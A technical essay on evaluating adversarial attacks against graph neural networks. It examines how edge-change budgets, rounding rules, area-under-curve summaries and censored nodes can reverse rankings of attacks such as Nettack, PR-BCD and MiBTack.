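|---|---|---|
| Five edges | 5 | 5 |
| Degree plus two | 5 | 22 |
| Full degree | 3 | 20 |
| Half the degree | 1 | 10 |
| A tenth of the degree | 0 | 2 |
| 1% of all edges (Cora) | A share of 79 | A share of 79 |
| Degree plus two, edges and features together | 5 links or words | 22 links or words |

A budget of five edges and a budget of degree plus two both allow five edge changes for a node with three links, but for a node with 20 links the second allows 22, over four times as many.

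A budget shared across the graph doesn't set how many changes any single node gets. The version of Cora that Zügner and colleagues used has 7,981 edges, so 1% allows 79 changes in the whole graph. If the attacker spread them in proportion to degree, the two nodes would get 0.03 and 0.2 changes on average. The same percentage also allows more changes per node on a denser graph. On the political blogs graph, it allows 167 changes for 1,222 nodes, about five times as many per node as on Cora.

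Percentages can make a large attack sound small. Geisler and colleagues found that changing roughly 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60% on Products, a graph of 2.4 million nodes. The file size they list implies more than 120 million stored edges. Even if the file stores every edge twice, 2% is over a million changes.

Zügner and colleagues count edges and features together. With $X$ for the features and $A$ for the adjacency matrix, their limit is

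$$\sum_{u,i}|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}|+\sum_{u<v}|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}|\le\Delta.$$

Adding one word to a paper therefore uses as much of the budget as adding one link. Changing links moved the surrogate's loss more than changing words did, so an attack that only changes words achieves less with the same budget. The formula also gives odd results when features aren't zeros and ones. In the arXiv graph, each paper has 128 continuous features, and ten changes of 0.1 would use as much of the budget as one link.

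### One edge, two matrix entries

If papers $u$ and $v$ become linked, both $A_{uv}$ and $A_{vu}$ change from 0 to 1. The formula above counts this once because it sums only over pairs with $u<v$. Mujkanovic and colleagues count entries over the whole matrix and write the limit as $2\Delta$, which also allows $\Delta$ edge changes. Geisler and colleagues count over the whole matrix too, but they write the limit as $\Delta$ and describe it as the number of altered entries. Under a literal reading, a budget of 10 would allow only five undirected edge changes. However, they search only one half of the matrix when the graph is undirected, so in practice each edge probably counts once.

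The same ambiguity appears in the benchmark's pseudocode for L¹D-RND, the nearly random baseline. The attack keeps changing edges while $|A-A'|<\Delta$. If this expression counted both matrix entries for each edge, a budget of two would stop the attack after one edge, and the results for budgets of one and two would be about the same. But the success rate against a GCN on Cora rose from 13.2% with a budget of one to 22.5% with a budget of two, so the code presumably counts each edge once.

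A twofold difference in budget matters a great deal when budgets are small. Against a GCN on PubMed, Nettack flipped 33.7% of the targets with one edge and 55.7% with two. That 22-point difference is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six published attacks at either budget.

### Five nodes and two attacks

Suppose attack A needs 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 edge changes to flip a model's predictions for five nodes, and attack B needs 2 for each.

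| Budget | Attack A | Attack B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 0% |
| 2–4 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

A's inventors could test with a budget of one edge change and report that A leads B by 60 points. B's inventors could allow three changes and report that B leads A by 40. Someone with a faster version of either attack could allow five and report that it matches the other attack in a fraction of the running time. All three results would be correct, and they could arise without any cheating, since each team might keep the budget from its previous paper.

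The rule for setting each node's budget can also determine which attack wins. Suppose the first three nodes have two links each and the other two have ten. A budget of half the degree allows one change for each of the first three nodes and five for each of the others. A then flips all five nodes and B flips only the two well-connected ones, so A wins by 100% to 40%. A fixed budget of three edges per node allows a similar total number of changes (15 instead of 13), but B wins by 100% to 60%. With a budget of degree plus two, both attacks flip all five nodes.

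### Ceilings and floors

When the budget is large, every competent attack flips nearly all the targets, so their success rates barely differ. In the Nettack experiments, Nettack flipped 99% of the GCN's targets on Cora and the gradient attack flipped 97%. On the political blogs dataset, the figures were 94% and 59%. Someone who had tested the attacks only on Cora would have concluded that how an attack chooses its edges hardly matters.

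The budgets were larger on the blogs than on Cora. A node of average degree has about six links on Cora and 27 on the blogs, so a budget of degree plus two allows roughly eight changes on Cora and 29 on the blogs. Whether a budget is generous therefore depends on how hard the targets are to attack. On Cora, the surrogate's average margin became negative after about three changes, and every node with a link has a budget of at least three.

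The ceiling can also be well below 100%. These are evasion success rates from the benchmark for a GCN on PubMed:

| Edge changes | FGA | Nettack | GOttack |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 35.6% | 33.7% | 35.9% |
| 2 | 47.6% | 55.7% | 48.0% |
| 3 | 55.3% | 57.5% | 56.1% |
| 4 | 58.4% | 58.7% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 58.0% | 58.7% | 59.6% |

A paper that tested only a budget of two edges would report a clear win for Nettack, while one that tested only five would rank GOttack first, by just seven predictions out of 750. Nettack gained 22 points from the second edge but only three from the next three combined, presumably because the remaining targets were too hard for a five-edge budget.

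At the other extreme, the budget can be so small that nearly every attack fails. On Citeseer, the defence GNNGuard held all seven attacks to between 3.1% and 4.7% when they could change one edge and the model was not retrained. Nettack and L¹D-RND tied at 4.7%. With five edges, Nettack reached 20.5% and L¹D-RND only 11.1%, so the tie at one edge was a poor guide to which attack was better.

Ceilings and floors also make real differences harder to detect statistically. Suppose one attack has a small, constant advantage $\delta$ in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. If the success rate is $p$, the gap between the two attacks is about $p(1-p)\,\delta$. With $n$ random targets, the gap measured in standard errors is then proportional to

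$$\delta\sqrt{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

Detecting a given advantage of one attack over another takes the fewest targets when the success rate is 50%. It takes about five times as many at 95% and 25 times as many at 99%. An experimenter with few targets should therefore include budgets at which the attacks succeed about half the time.

No single budget does this for every graph. Geisler and colleagues compared PR-BCD with SGA, with budgets set to three different fractions of the target's degree. The table shows PR-BCD's lead in evasion attacks, in percentage points.

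| Budget | Cora, GCN | Cora, SGC | arXiv, GCN |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% of degree | 2 | 8 | 34 |
| 50% of degree | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| 100% of degree | 14 | 2 | 2 |

The gap between the two attacks is largest at the smallest budget on the arXiv graph, but smallest at that budget on the Cora GCN. On arXiv, both attacks succeed almost every time when the budget equals the target's full degree. On Cora, the smallest budget may have allowed only one edge change for many targets, which leaves little room for a better search to help.

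### Rankings that reverse with the budget

Ngo and colleagues report in the text of their benchmark that the leading attack on the three smaller citation networks changed with the budget. With one edge change, PR-BCD had the highest evasion success rate in four of 12 settings, more settings than any other attack. They say Nettack led in 36 of 48 settings with two to five edge changes.

The count for PR-BCD matches the tables, but its lead is narrow, since L¹D-RND came first in three settings. The count also does not show that PR-BCD is the strongest attack on average. Over the eight settings on Cora and Citeseer, PR-BCD's mean success rate at one edge was 27.3%, compared with 26.4% for Nettack. On PubMed, Nettack did better than PR-BCD against both the GCN and GraphSAGE.

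The count for Nettack seems to be slightly wrong. The appendix gives it 12 wins on Cora, 13 on Citeseer and 11 on PubMed. These do add up to 36, but out of 60 settings, because they include the one-edge budget. At least one of the wins was at one edge, against the GIN on Citeseer, so Nettack can have led in at most 35 of the 48 settings with larger budgets. That is still more than 70%, and the reversal is easy to find in individual settings. These are the evasion results for GraphSAGE on Cora:

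| Edge changes | Nettack | PR-BCD | FGA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 22.0% | 25.1% | 22.9% |
| 2 | 41.9% | 35.5% | 31.1% |
| 3 | 55.6% | 43.1% | 39.2% |
| 4 | 60.9% | 45.7% | 49.5% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 51.1% | 55.3% |

PR-BCD goes from first of the three attacks to last as the budget grows. Its lead over Nettack at one edge is only about two standard errors, even if all 15 runs are treated as independent, while Nettack's lead at five edges is more than four. So the evidence that Nettack is better at larger budgets is much stronger than the evidence that PR-BCD is better at one edge.

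The victim model seems to be part of the explanation. PR-BCD stayed ahead of Nettack at all five budgets on Cora and Citeseer when the victim was a GCN, the same kind of model as PR-BCD's surrogate.

L¹D-RND produces an even sharper reversal. In the PubMed poisoning tests against PNA, it flipped 39.3% of the targets with one edge, compared with 30.5% for Nettack. With three edges, Nettack rose to 45.9% and L¹D-RND fell to 20.7%. An attacker allowed three edges could stop after one, so the fall comes from how the L¹D-RND baseline uses its budget, or from chance. The one-edge result had a standard deviation of 26 points between runs, so chance plausibly explains part of the fall. An envelope that carries forward the best result from smaller budgets would remove the fall but also preserve a lucky result at one edge.

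On Squirrel, L¹D-RND moved the other way. Against a GCN without retraining, it was 45 points behind PR-BCD at a budget of one edge, three points ahead at three edges and within two points at five. Comparing the attacks only at one edge would make L¹D-RND, which needs little compute, look far weaker than PR-BCD, while comparing them only at five would make PR-BCD's long search look unnecessary.

Even which networks appear more vulnerable can depend on the budget. Ngo and colleagues report success rates averaged over attacks and undefended models. With a budget of one edge, the average is 34.0% on the Wikipedia networks and 27.8% on the citation networks. With five edges, the order reverses, with 46.9% on the Wikipedia networks and 52.2% on the citation networks. A claim that one kind of graph is more fragile than another therefore needs to state the budget.

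### Budgets that round to zero

A budget of a tenth of a node's degree is less than one edge for any node with fewer than ten links. On Cora, the average degree is below ten. An experimenter can leave such nodes out, round their budgets up to one, or allow them no changes, in which case no attack can change their predicted class.

Geisler and colleagues leave out nodes whose budget is less than one edge, so their set of targets changes with the budget. Attacks can still be compared fairly at a single budget, but the points along a curve describe different sets of nodes. PR-BCD's success rate against the Cora GCN rose from 38% with a budget of a quarter of each target's degree to 65% at half and 96% at the full degree, while the minimum degree among the targets fell from four to two to one. Part of the rise may come from the larger budget and part from including nodes with few links, whose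 predicted classes are easier to change.

Such a curve could even fall as the budget grows. Suppose an attack flips 60% of the nodes with at least ten links when its budget is a tenth of each node's degree. With a budget of a quarter of the degree, it flips 70% of those nodes but only 30% of the newly included nodes with four to nine links, most of which get a budget of one edge. If each group makes up half the targets at the larger budget, the overall rate drops to 50%, even though the attack flips more of the nodes that were already in the experiment.

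Rounding also matters above zero. In the averaging model used earlier, a target with $d$ links flips once the attacker has added more than $(d+1)/3$ edges. Half the degree is enough for every node with more than two links if the budget can be a fraction. Rounded down, it behaves erratically:

| Degree | Changes needed | Half the degree, rounded down | Flips |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | No |
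| 3 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | No |
| 6 | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | Yes |

The attack succeeds on the node with four links and fails on the one with five only because of how the budget is rounded. In a sparse citation network, where many nodes have about this many links, a different rounding rule could noticeably change the success rate.

Using only nodes that qualify at the smallest budget keeps the targets fixed. But if that budget is a tenth of a node's degree, only nodes with at least ten links remain, so the results don't cover most of Cora. Rounding up keeps every node in the experiment, but a node with one link then gets a budget of 100% of its degree, even though the plot is labeled 10%.

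### Comparing results from unequal budgets

An attack can reach a lower margin by making more changes. In the averaging model, suppose the target and its three neighbours each contribute +2. Attack A adds neighbours that contribute −6, and attack B adds neighbours that contribute −4. A is stronger at equal budgets. After two changes, the margin is −0.67 under A and 0, exactly at the boundary, under B. After four changes, it is −2 under A and −1 under B. Comparing A after two changes with B after four would wrongly rank B as stronger.

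The same problem arises when a single attack gets different budgets on different nodes. With a budget of degree plus two, attack A gets five changes on the target with three links and 22 on a similar target with 20 links. It lowers their margins to −2.44 and −2.09, so the two nodes look about equally fragile, but only because the second got more changes. With five changes, the second node's margin is 0.46 and the model still classifies it correctly.

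Zügner and colleagues plot the surrogate's loss after each number of changes, so the variants of Nettack can be compared at equal budgets. Their margin plots for the victim models instead set each target's budget to its degree plus two. Those plots compare attacks on the same targets fairly, but they can't show which targets are more robust, because targets with different degrees have different budgets.

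Comparing evasion with poisoning can lead to a similar mistake. In the tests by Mujkanovic and colleagues, SVD-GCN's accuracy fell further under evasion than under poisoning, but the evasion attack could change twice as many edges. The result therefore doesn't show that evasion does more damage to this defence.

### Equal budgets with unequal constraints

Two attacks with the same budget may have different rules about how they can use it. Nettack's changes, for example, must also pass tests on the degree distribution and on word combinations. The degree test is so strict that 95% of the time it would reject two sets of degrees drawn from the same power law.

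Mujkanovic and colleagues impose no limit beyond the number of edges. If $\Phi'$ is the set of altered graphs that also pass Nettack's tests, and $\Phi$ is the set that only respects the budget, then $\Phi'$ is contained in $\Phi$, and

$$\min_{A'\in\Phi'}M_v(A')\ \ge\ \min_{A'\in\Phi}M_v(A').$$

An extra rule about which changes are allowed can never help an attacker who searches perfectly, and it may hurt. Suppose a node has a margin of 1.0 and four possible changes would lower that margin by 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, with the effects adding up. The first three are enough to flip the node's classification. If a test forbids the first change, the other three lower the margin by only 0.9 and the classification stays the same. An attack that obeys the test would look weaker at a budget of three, even if its search is perfect.

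The test probably rejects few changes in a network with thousands of nodes, because a few new links barely change the degree distribution. It should matter more in small graphs or with large budgets. Zügner and colleagues also ran Nettack without its constraints and found that the constrained version still succeeded on the surrogate, although the constraints changed what it altered. Without the constraints, Nettack often used words that are unlikely for a paper's subject, such as "david" in papers on neural networks.

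Random insertion could only add edges, while Nettack could add or remove edges and change words. On the surrogate, changing both edges and words made a stronger attack than changing either alone. So part of Nettack's lead over random insertion at the same budget may come from its wider choice of changes rather than from a better search.

An attack can miss a better edge because its search is limited or because the rules forbid that edge, and only the first should count against it. SGA, for example, searches only a small subgraph, although the rules also allow edges outside it. Missing a better edge that the rules allow is therefore a weakness of the attack. Running every attack with and without the extra rules would separate the two cases, but it would double the number of experiments.

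### Fixed or degree-based budgets?

The argument for degree-based budgets is that they keep hard-to-attack nodes in the comparison. In the averaging model, a node with 20 links needs eight changes, so every attack that adds neighbours of this strength fails on it if the limit is five. The experiment then cannot show which attack is better on such nodes. Five new links are also more conspicuous on a node that had three than on one that had 100, so a budget that grows with the degree may be closer to the number of changes an attacker could make undetected.

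But the usual rules follow this reasoning only loosely. A budget of degree plus two allows three changes for a node with one link, which is 300% of its degree, and 102 changes for a node with 100 links, which is 102%. This is a problem if the budget is meant to limit how conspicuous the attack is, because the rule allows proportionally more changes to nodes with few links, where changes stand out most. A budget set as a fixed fraction of the degree avoids this but runs into the rounding problem.

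Fixed budgets make more sense if each change takes the attacker about the same effort or money. A fraudster who pays for every fake connection pays over four times as much for 22 as for five. Degree-based budgets hide this difference, which is one of the main reasons well-connected nodes are safer. Ngo and colleagues regard changing a single edge as realistic, and that budget is the same for every node. But equal difficulty is also an assumption, since a link to a prominent account may be much harder to get than a link to an abandoned one.

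Fixed budgets seem the better default for ranking attacks, because the targets can stay the same at every budget and nothing has to be rounded. The range should extend well beyond five edges to cover nodes with many links. If a paper reports each target's result at every number of edges, readers can also apply a degree-based rule afterwards by looking up each node's result at the budget the rule gives it.

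Some attacks produce these results with little extra computation. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that a greedy attack makes one change at a time, so a run with a large budget also yields the attacks for all smaller ones. PGD and PR-BCD optimise for a particular budget, and their best five edges may not include their best four, so they need a new run for each budget. In the benchmark, Nettack took 63 seconds to attack 50 Cora targets with five changes each, which would cover all five budgets. PR-BCD took about 160 seconds at each budget, or about 13 and a half minutes for all five.

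## How can results at many budgets be summarised fairly?

A curve of adversarial accuracy against budget shows an attack's result at every budget, so nobody has to pick a budget in advance. But researchers usually reduce the curve to a single number to rank attacks in a table.

### Drawing the curve

A greedy attack gives the whole curve in one run, while projected gradient descent (PGD) needs a separate run for each budget. For attacks like PGD, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests using binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each example. If PGD flips a node with 16 changes, the experimenter tries eight, then four or twelve, and so on. Four runs after the first are enough, provided that a larger budget never does worse. Approximate attacks sometimes do not meet this condition. The nearly random L¹D-RND, for example, flipped fewer targets with three edges than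 with one. The search then still returns a budget that works, but it may not be the smallest.

### The area under the curve

If $c(b)$ is the adversarial accuracy at budget $b$, the area under the curve up to a largest budget $B$ is

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\int_0^B c(b)\,db.$$

A smaller area means a stronger attack or a weaker model. Mujkanovic and colleagues use this area for local attacks, with budgets of up to twice the target's degree. They stop there because, by that budget, their attacks had changed the model's prediction for virtually every target.

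Under a global attack, accuracy keeps falling even at unreasonably large budgets, so it's unclear where to stop. Mujkanovic and colleagues stop at the budget $b_0$ where the envelope, the curve of the strongest attack at each budget, falls to the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). This plain neural network uses only each node's own features. Beyond $b_0$, a defender would do better to throw the edges away. The relative area under the curve is

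$$\mathrm{RAUC}=\int_0^{b_0}\big(c(b)-a_{\mathrm{MLP}}\big)\,db,\qquad c(b_0)=a_{\mathrm{MLP}}.$$

For example, suppose the MLP's accuracy is 70%, and a GNN's accuracy falls linearly from 82% on the clean graph to 74% with 2% of the edges changed and 66% with 4%. The GNN's curve meets the MLP's accuracy at 3%, and the area under the curve and above 70% is 16 + 2 = 18.

Mujkanovic and colleagues then rescale the result so that 0 matches the MLP and 1 means perfect accuracy, but they don't specify in the main text which range of budgets they use for the perfect score. Over the 3% in this example, a perfect model would have an area of 90, so the GNN would score 0.20. Over 15%, the largest global budget they tested, the GNN would score only 0.04. If another GNN needed twice as many changes to reach each accuracy, its score would double to 0.08 over the fixed 15% range, but would stay at 0.20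 if the range doubled to 6%, hiding its greater robustness.

The relative area also depends heavily on clean accuracy. If a model starts $h$ points above the MLP and loses $s$ points for each percent of edges changed, the area is a triangle of size $h^2/(2s)$. Doubling the initial lead therefore quadruples the area, even if the model loses accuracy just as fast. Mujkanovic and colleagues wanted a measure that penalises defences for giving up clean accuracy. They also report that more accurate models tended to have larger relative areas, and conclude that accuracy and robustness don't trade off, but part of that correlation results from how the area is calculated.

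When two curves cross, the area under them can hide large differences in both directions. In the tests by Ngo and colleagues against GraphSAGE on Cora, PR-BCD lowered accuracy by two to four points more than FGA with one to three edge changes, but by about four points less with four or five changes. Averaged over the five budgets, adversarial accuracy was 59.9% under PR-BCD and 60.4% under FGA. These averages are nearly equal, although the better attack depends on how many edges the attacker can change.

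Crossing curves are common on image models too. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that 17 defences on the CIFAR-10 image dataset moved by at least five places in the ranking as the budget varied, under one measure of perturbation size. They rank each defence by the area between its curve and the best result any defence achieved at each budget. This gives a single ranking without a reference budget, but the ranking still depends on how much weight each budget gets.

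### Attacks that search for the smallest budget

A minimum-budget attack looks for the fewest changes that flip each node, instead of the most damage within a fixed budget. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, introduced the first one for GNNs, called MiBTack. Its objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_0\quad\text{such that } M_v(\delta)<0,$$

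where $\delta$ marks the edges to flip at the target, $\|\delta\|_0$ counts them, and $M_v(\delta)$ is the target's probability margin after the flips.

PGD can't handle this condition directly, because the set of changes that flip a GNN's prediction has a complicated shape. MiBTack therefore alternates between two easier steps. It first takes a gradient step under the current budget $\Delta$ and keeps only the $\Delta$ most promising flips. It then makes those flips in full, checks the prediction and updates the budget:

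$$\Delta\leftarrow\begin{cases}\min\big(\Delta-1,\ (1-\beta)\Delta\big)&\text{if the prediction flipped},\\ \max\big(\Delta+1,\ (1+\beta)\Delta\big)&\text{if it did not}.\end{cases}$$

Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so a successful attack lowers a budget of five to four, and a failed one raises it to six. A budget of 50 changes to 45 or 55. The budget keeps crossing the point where the prediction flips, and MiBTack stores the smallest successful set of perturbations.

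When there are several wrong classes, it matters which one the attack targets first. For one Cora paper, the GCN gave the true class a probability of 0.857 and no wrong class more than 0.055. The most likely wrong class is so little ahead of the others that one of them may be easier to reach. MiBTack therefore tries a one-edge attack towards each wrong class and starts with the one that lowers the margin most.

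Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 randomly chosen test nodes in each of four networks. This table gives the total number of changes made against a GCN by MiBTack and by a version that uses a greedy search instead of the changing budget. Both versions caused the GCN to misclassify every target.

| Network | Greedy version | MiBTack | MiBTack, per target | Saving |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 1.32 | 14% |
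| Citeseer | 484 | 444 | 1.78 | 8% |
| Political blogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 7.84 | 4% |
| PubMed | 357 | 348 | 1.39 | 3% |

Zhang and colleagues say that MiBTack improved most on the blog network, where greedy attacks need many steps and can accumulate errors. Compared with the greedy version, MiBTack saved the most edges there (77), but it saved a much larger percentage on Cora. The greedy search was already close to MiBTack on three of the four networks.

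The comparison with PGD and PR-BCD is less fair. Zhang and colleagues gave these attacks a budget equal to each target's degree, and each attack used about 770 changes on the Cora GCN. That total reflects the budget rule, since neither attack was trying to use fewer edges. A binary search over budgets would have been a better test. Zhang and colleagues consider it too slow, but four runs of 200 gradient steps add up to 800 steps, the same number they allowed MiBTack after it first reached the boundary. MiBTack did settle faster, within about 200 iterations.

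### Why the final margins can't be compared

MiBTack stops at the smallest set of changes that flips a target, so its margins end up just below zero. On the blogs, Zhang and colleagues plotted margins closer to zero for MiBTack than for FGA and Nettack, which they also stopped at the first flip. PR-BCD, with its degree-based budget, pushed many margins much lower but failed to flip some targets. A ranking by mean margin could therefore put MiBTack last even though it flipped every target with the fewest changes.

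A margin near zero isn't an advantage in itself, although Zhang and colleagues present the small negative margins as a sign of a finer search. If two attacks both change a node's classification by altering two edges, the one with the lower margin is at least as good and probably more likely to survive retraining. Attacks should be ranked first by the number of changes they make, with the margin used only to break ties.

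For poisoning, MiBTack can aim for a margin below $-\gamma$ instead of zero. (The paper prints the condition as $M_v<\gamma$, presumably missing a minus sign, since a larger $\gamma$ would otherwise make the condition easier to meet.) Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.20 left fewer targets correctly classified after retraining but required changing more edges.

### The area is an average number of changes

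The area under the curve and the minimum budget look like different measures, but they give the same number when budgets are whole edges. Take the two attacks from the previous section, where attack A needs 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5 changes to flip five nodes and attack B needs 2 for each. The accuracy stays constant between whole numbers of edges, so each curve is a series of steps:

| Attack | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | Area |
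|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 100% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 2.6 |
| B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |

The mean number of changes is (1 + 1 + 1 + 5 + 5)/5 = 2.6 for A and 2.0 for B. The reason is that a node that flips after $N_v$ changes adds to the accuracy for exactly $N_v$ steps. In general,

$$\int_0^B c(b)\,db=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\sum_{b=0}^{B-1}\mathbf 1[N_v>b]=\frac1{|T|}\sum_{v\in T}\min(N_v,B).$$

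A node that the model misclassifies on the clean graph has $N_v=0$. The formula also requires that a flipped node count as flipped at every larger budget. An envelope meets this condition because it carries earlier successes forward. MiBTack's average of 1.32 changes per target on Cora is therefore also the area under its curve.

Medical statisticians use the same identity. *Augmenting the logrank test in the design of clinical trials* defines the restricted mean survival time as the mean of patients' survival times, each cut off at a chosen horizon. This mean equals the area under the survival curve up to that horizon. Here, nodes correspond to patients and the number of changes corresponds to time.

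The match can break if the plot joins the points with straight lines, as the curves of Mujkanovic and colleagues do. The area is then half an edge smaller for any attack that takes accuracy from 100% to zero (2.1 for A and 1.5 for B), but the order of A and B doesn't change.

Measuring the budget relative to degree can change which attack ranks as stronger. The area is then the mean of $N_v$, the number of edges the attack needs at node $v$, divided by the node's degree. Suppose the first three nodes have two links each and the last two have ten. Attack A needs half the degree at every node, so its area is 0.5. Attack B needs the full degree at the first three nodes and a fifth of it at the last two, so its area is 0.68. A is therefore stronger on this measure, although B is stronger when the budget is counted in edges.

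### Nodes that never flip

Some nodes survive the largest budget tested, $B$. For these, the experimenter knows only that the attack would need more than $B$ changes to succeed. Statisticians call such a value censored.

The easiest response is to leave these nodes out, but this makes weak attacks look good. If the experiment stops at four edges, A flips three nodes and fails on two. Its mean over successes is 1.0, below B's 2.0, although A's mean over all five nodes without the limit is 2.6. Improving an attack can even worsen its score. If A flipped the last two nodes with four edges each, its mean over successes would rise from 1.0 to 2.2.

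*Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019), a paper on image attacks, averages the size of the change over successful attacks only, on the grounds that a failed attack has no meaningful size. It also reports the success probability, so readers can at least see how many failures the average leaves out. The averages of 3.21 and 2.54 changes that Chen and colleagues gave for FGA on Cora leave out no failures, because both versions flipped every target.

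Counting a failure as exactly $B$ changes also gives too low a mean. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* warns medical researchers against both shortcuts. With a largest budget of four, counting failures as four changes gives A a mean of 2.2 instead of 2.6. But 2.2 is the correct restricted mean up to four edges, so it is fine to report if the label includes the limit. The restricted mean also works for an MLP, whose full mean is infinite because no number of edge changes can flip its predictions.

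The median avoids most censoring, since it requires only that more than half of the nodes flip, but it doesn't reflect how hard the rest are to flip. A's median is 1 and B's is 2, so A ranks first by median, while B ranks first by mean.

Degree-based budgets complicate this because each node has its own limit. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which *Sample Size Recalculation in Adaptive Group Sequential Study Designs* uses for patients whose follow-up ends early, handles such data step by step. If four of ten nodes flip within two edges, three others reach their limit at two, and one of the remaining three flips at the third edge, the estimated accuracy at three edges is 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4.

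This estimate assumes that the three nodes that left the experiment would have flipped as often as the three that stayed. Under a degree-based budget, the nodes that leave early have few links and are usually easier to flip, so the estimate would probably be too high. Giving every node the same maximum budget avoids this problem.

### Where the budget axis should end

The choice of $B$ can decide which attack wins. *Augmenting the logrank test* points out that the difference between two restricted means can change sign when the curves cross, as it does here. Attack A's restricted mean is $(3+2B)/5$ for any $B$ between 1 and 5, while attack B's stays at 2 once $B$ reaches 2. The two means are equal at $B=3.5$, so attack A looks stronger if the axis ends before that point and attack B looks stronger if it ends after.

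*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends increasing the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds on every example. This exposes a broken attack, since an attack with no limit should always succeed. It also removes censoring, because no example is left with an unknown breaking point above the largest budget tested. On a graph, however, a few well-connected nodes might need dozens of changes each and dominate the mean number of changes.

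Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, choose the endpoint from the results. They compared 102 implementations of attacks on image models and combined the best result for each image into an ideal attack. The axis ends where this ideal attack has fooled the model on every image. With $\rho$ for the clean accuracy and $\mathrm{AUC}_*$ for the ideal attack's area, attack $a$ scores

$$\frac{\rho B-\mathrm{AUC}_a}{\rho B-\mathrm{AUC}_*},$$

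which is 1 if it matches the ideal attack and 0 if it achieves nothing before $B$.

This rule works badly with whole edges. In the five-node example, the ideal attack uses A on the first three nodes and B on the other two. It needs 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 changes, so the axis ends at two.

| Axis ends at | Area, A | Area, B | Score, A | Score, B |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
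| 3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Attack B flips all five nodes with two edges but scores zero, because the budget axis ends at exactly two edges. Attack A fails on two of the nodes at that budget but gets a perfect score. With images, few successes fall exactly on the endpoint because a change can have almost any size. On graphs, the axis should extend at least one edge beyond the last budget of interest.

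The MLP cutoff of Mujkanovic and colleagues has a clearer justification, but it is more relevant to defenders than to ranking attacks. Damage below the MLP's accuracy adds nothing to the score, so an attack that drives accuracy down to 10% can tie with one that stops at the MLP's level. A limit based on how large a perturbation an attacker could make would be more relevant for ranking attacks, although setting it requires knowing something about the attacker. In either case, once the curve exists, a paper can show the ranking for several endpoints without further experiments.

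### When the correct label changes

Summaries that include large budgets have another problem. If an attacker replaces most of a node's links, the new links may be good evidence for a different class, and a model that changes its prediction may be right to do so. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* using synthetic graphs, where they could calculate each node's most likely class.

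Their graphs have 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes of the same class are linked with a probability of 0.63%, and two of different classes with a probability of 0.15%, which gives each node roughly as many links of each kind as in Cora. Each node also has 21 features drawn from a bell curve around its class average. The distance $K$ between the two averages, in standard deviations, determines how informative the features are. At $K=1$, the best possible classifier is right 68.4% of the time using the features alone and 91.7% of the time using the links as well. At $K=5$, it is right 99.3% of the time using the features alone.

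For each value of $K$, Gosch and colleagues generated ten graphs and added a new node to each one 1,000 times. They linked the new node to nodes of the other class and checked whether this changed the prediction of the best classifier, which is based on how the graph was generated. The table gives the percentage of nodes whose predicted class changed.

| Links added | $K=0.1$ | $K=1$ | $K=2$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
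|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 14.1 | 6.2 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 25.7 | 3.4 |
| Degree | 75.7 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 21.9 | 3.2 |
| Degree plus two | 100 | 99.4 | 80.5 | 51.7 | 9.1 |

The 100% in the last row follows from the structure of the graphs. A link is 4.2 times as likely within a class as between classes, so each neighbour is equally strong evidence for its own class. When the features carry almost no information, the best guess is the majority class among the neighbours. A node with $d$ links has at most $d$ neighbours in its original class, so adding $d+2$ links to the other class always changes the majority. Zügner and colleagues gave Nettack this budget of $d+2$.

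These percentages describe what happens when the attacker uses the whole budget. Many predictions flip much earlier, so the percentages don't mean that most of Nettack's successes were false. When changing one edge is enough to flip a GCN's prediction, the node's correct label has usually stayed the same. Later flips are doubtful, which is a reason to record how many changes it takes to flip each node's prediction.

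Gosch and colleagues also measured the opposite mistake, which they call over-robustness, where a model keeps its old prediction after the correct answer has changed. They compared all the changes a model withstood with those it withstood before the best classifier switched. At $K=0.5$, with a budget equal to the degree, over-robustness made up 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness under a deliberately weak attack that linked the target to the most similar nodes of the other class. Under Nettack, it made up 11.4%. Strong attacks flip more predictions before the correct answer changes, so they leave less over-robustness to measure.

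The choice of attack also affected the ranking of models. With a strong attack, the usual ranking agreed with one that took changed labels into account, but with a weak attack the two could differ significantly.

The ideal classifier for Cora ML is unknown, so Gosch and colleagues could only look for a similar pattern there. Under a version of the weak attack, the median node with a single link withstood more than ten changes. They suspect the most resistant nodes are over-robust. But MiBTack needed only 1.32 changes per target on the version of Cora used to test it, so the high number is partly due to the weak attack.

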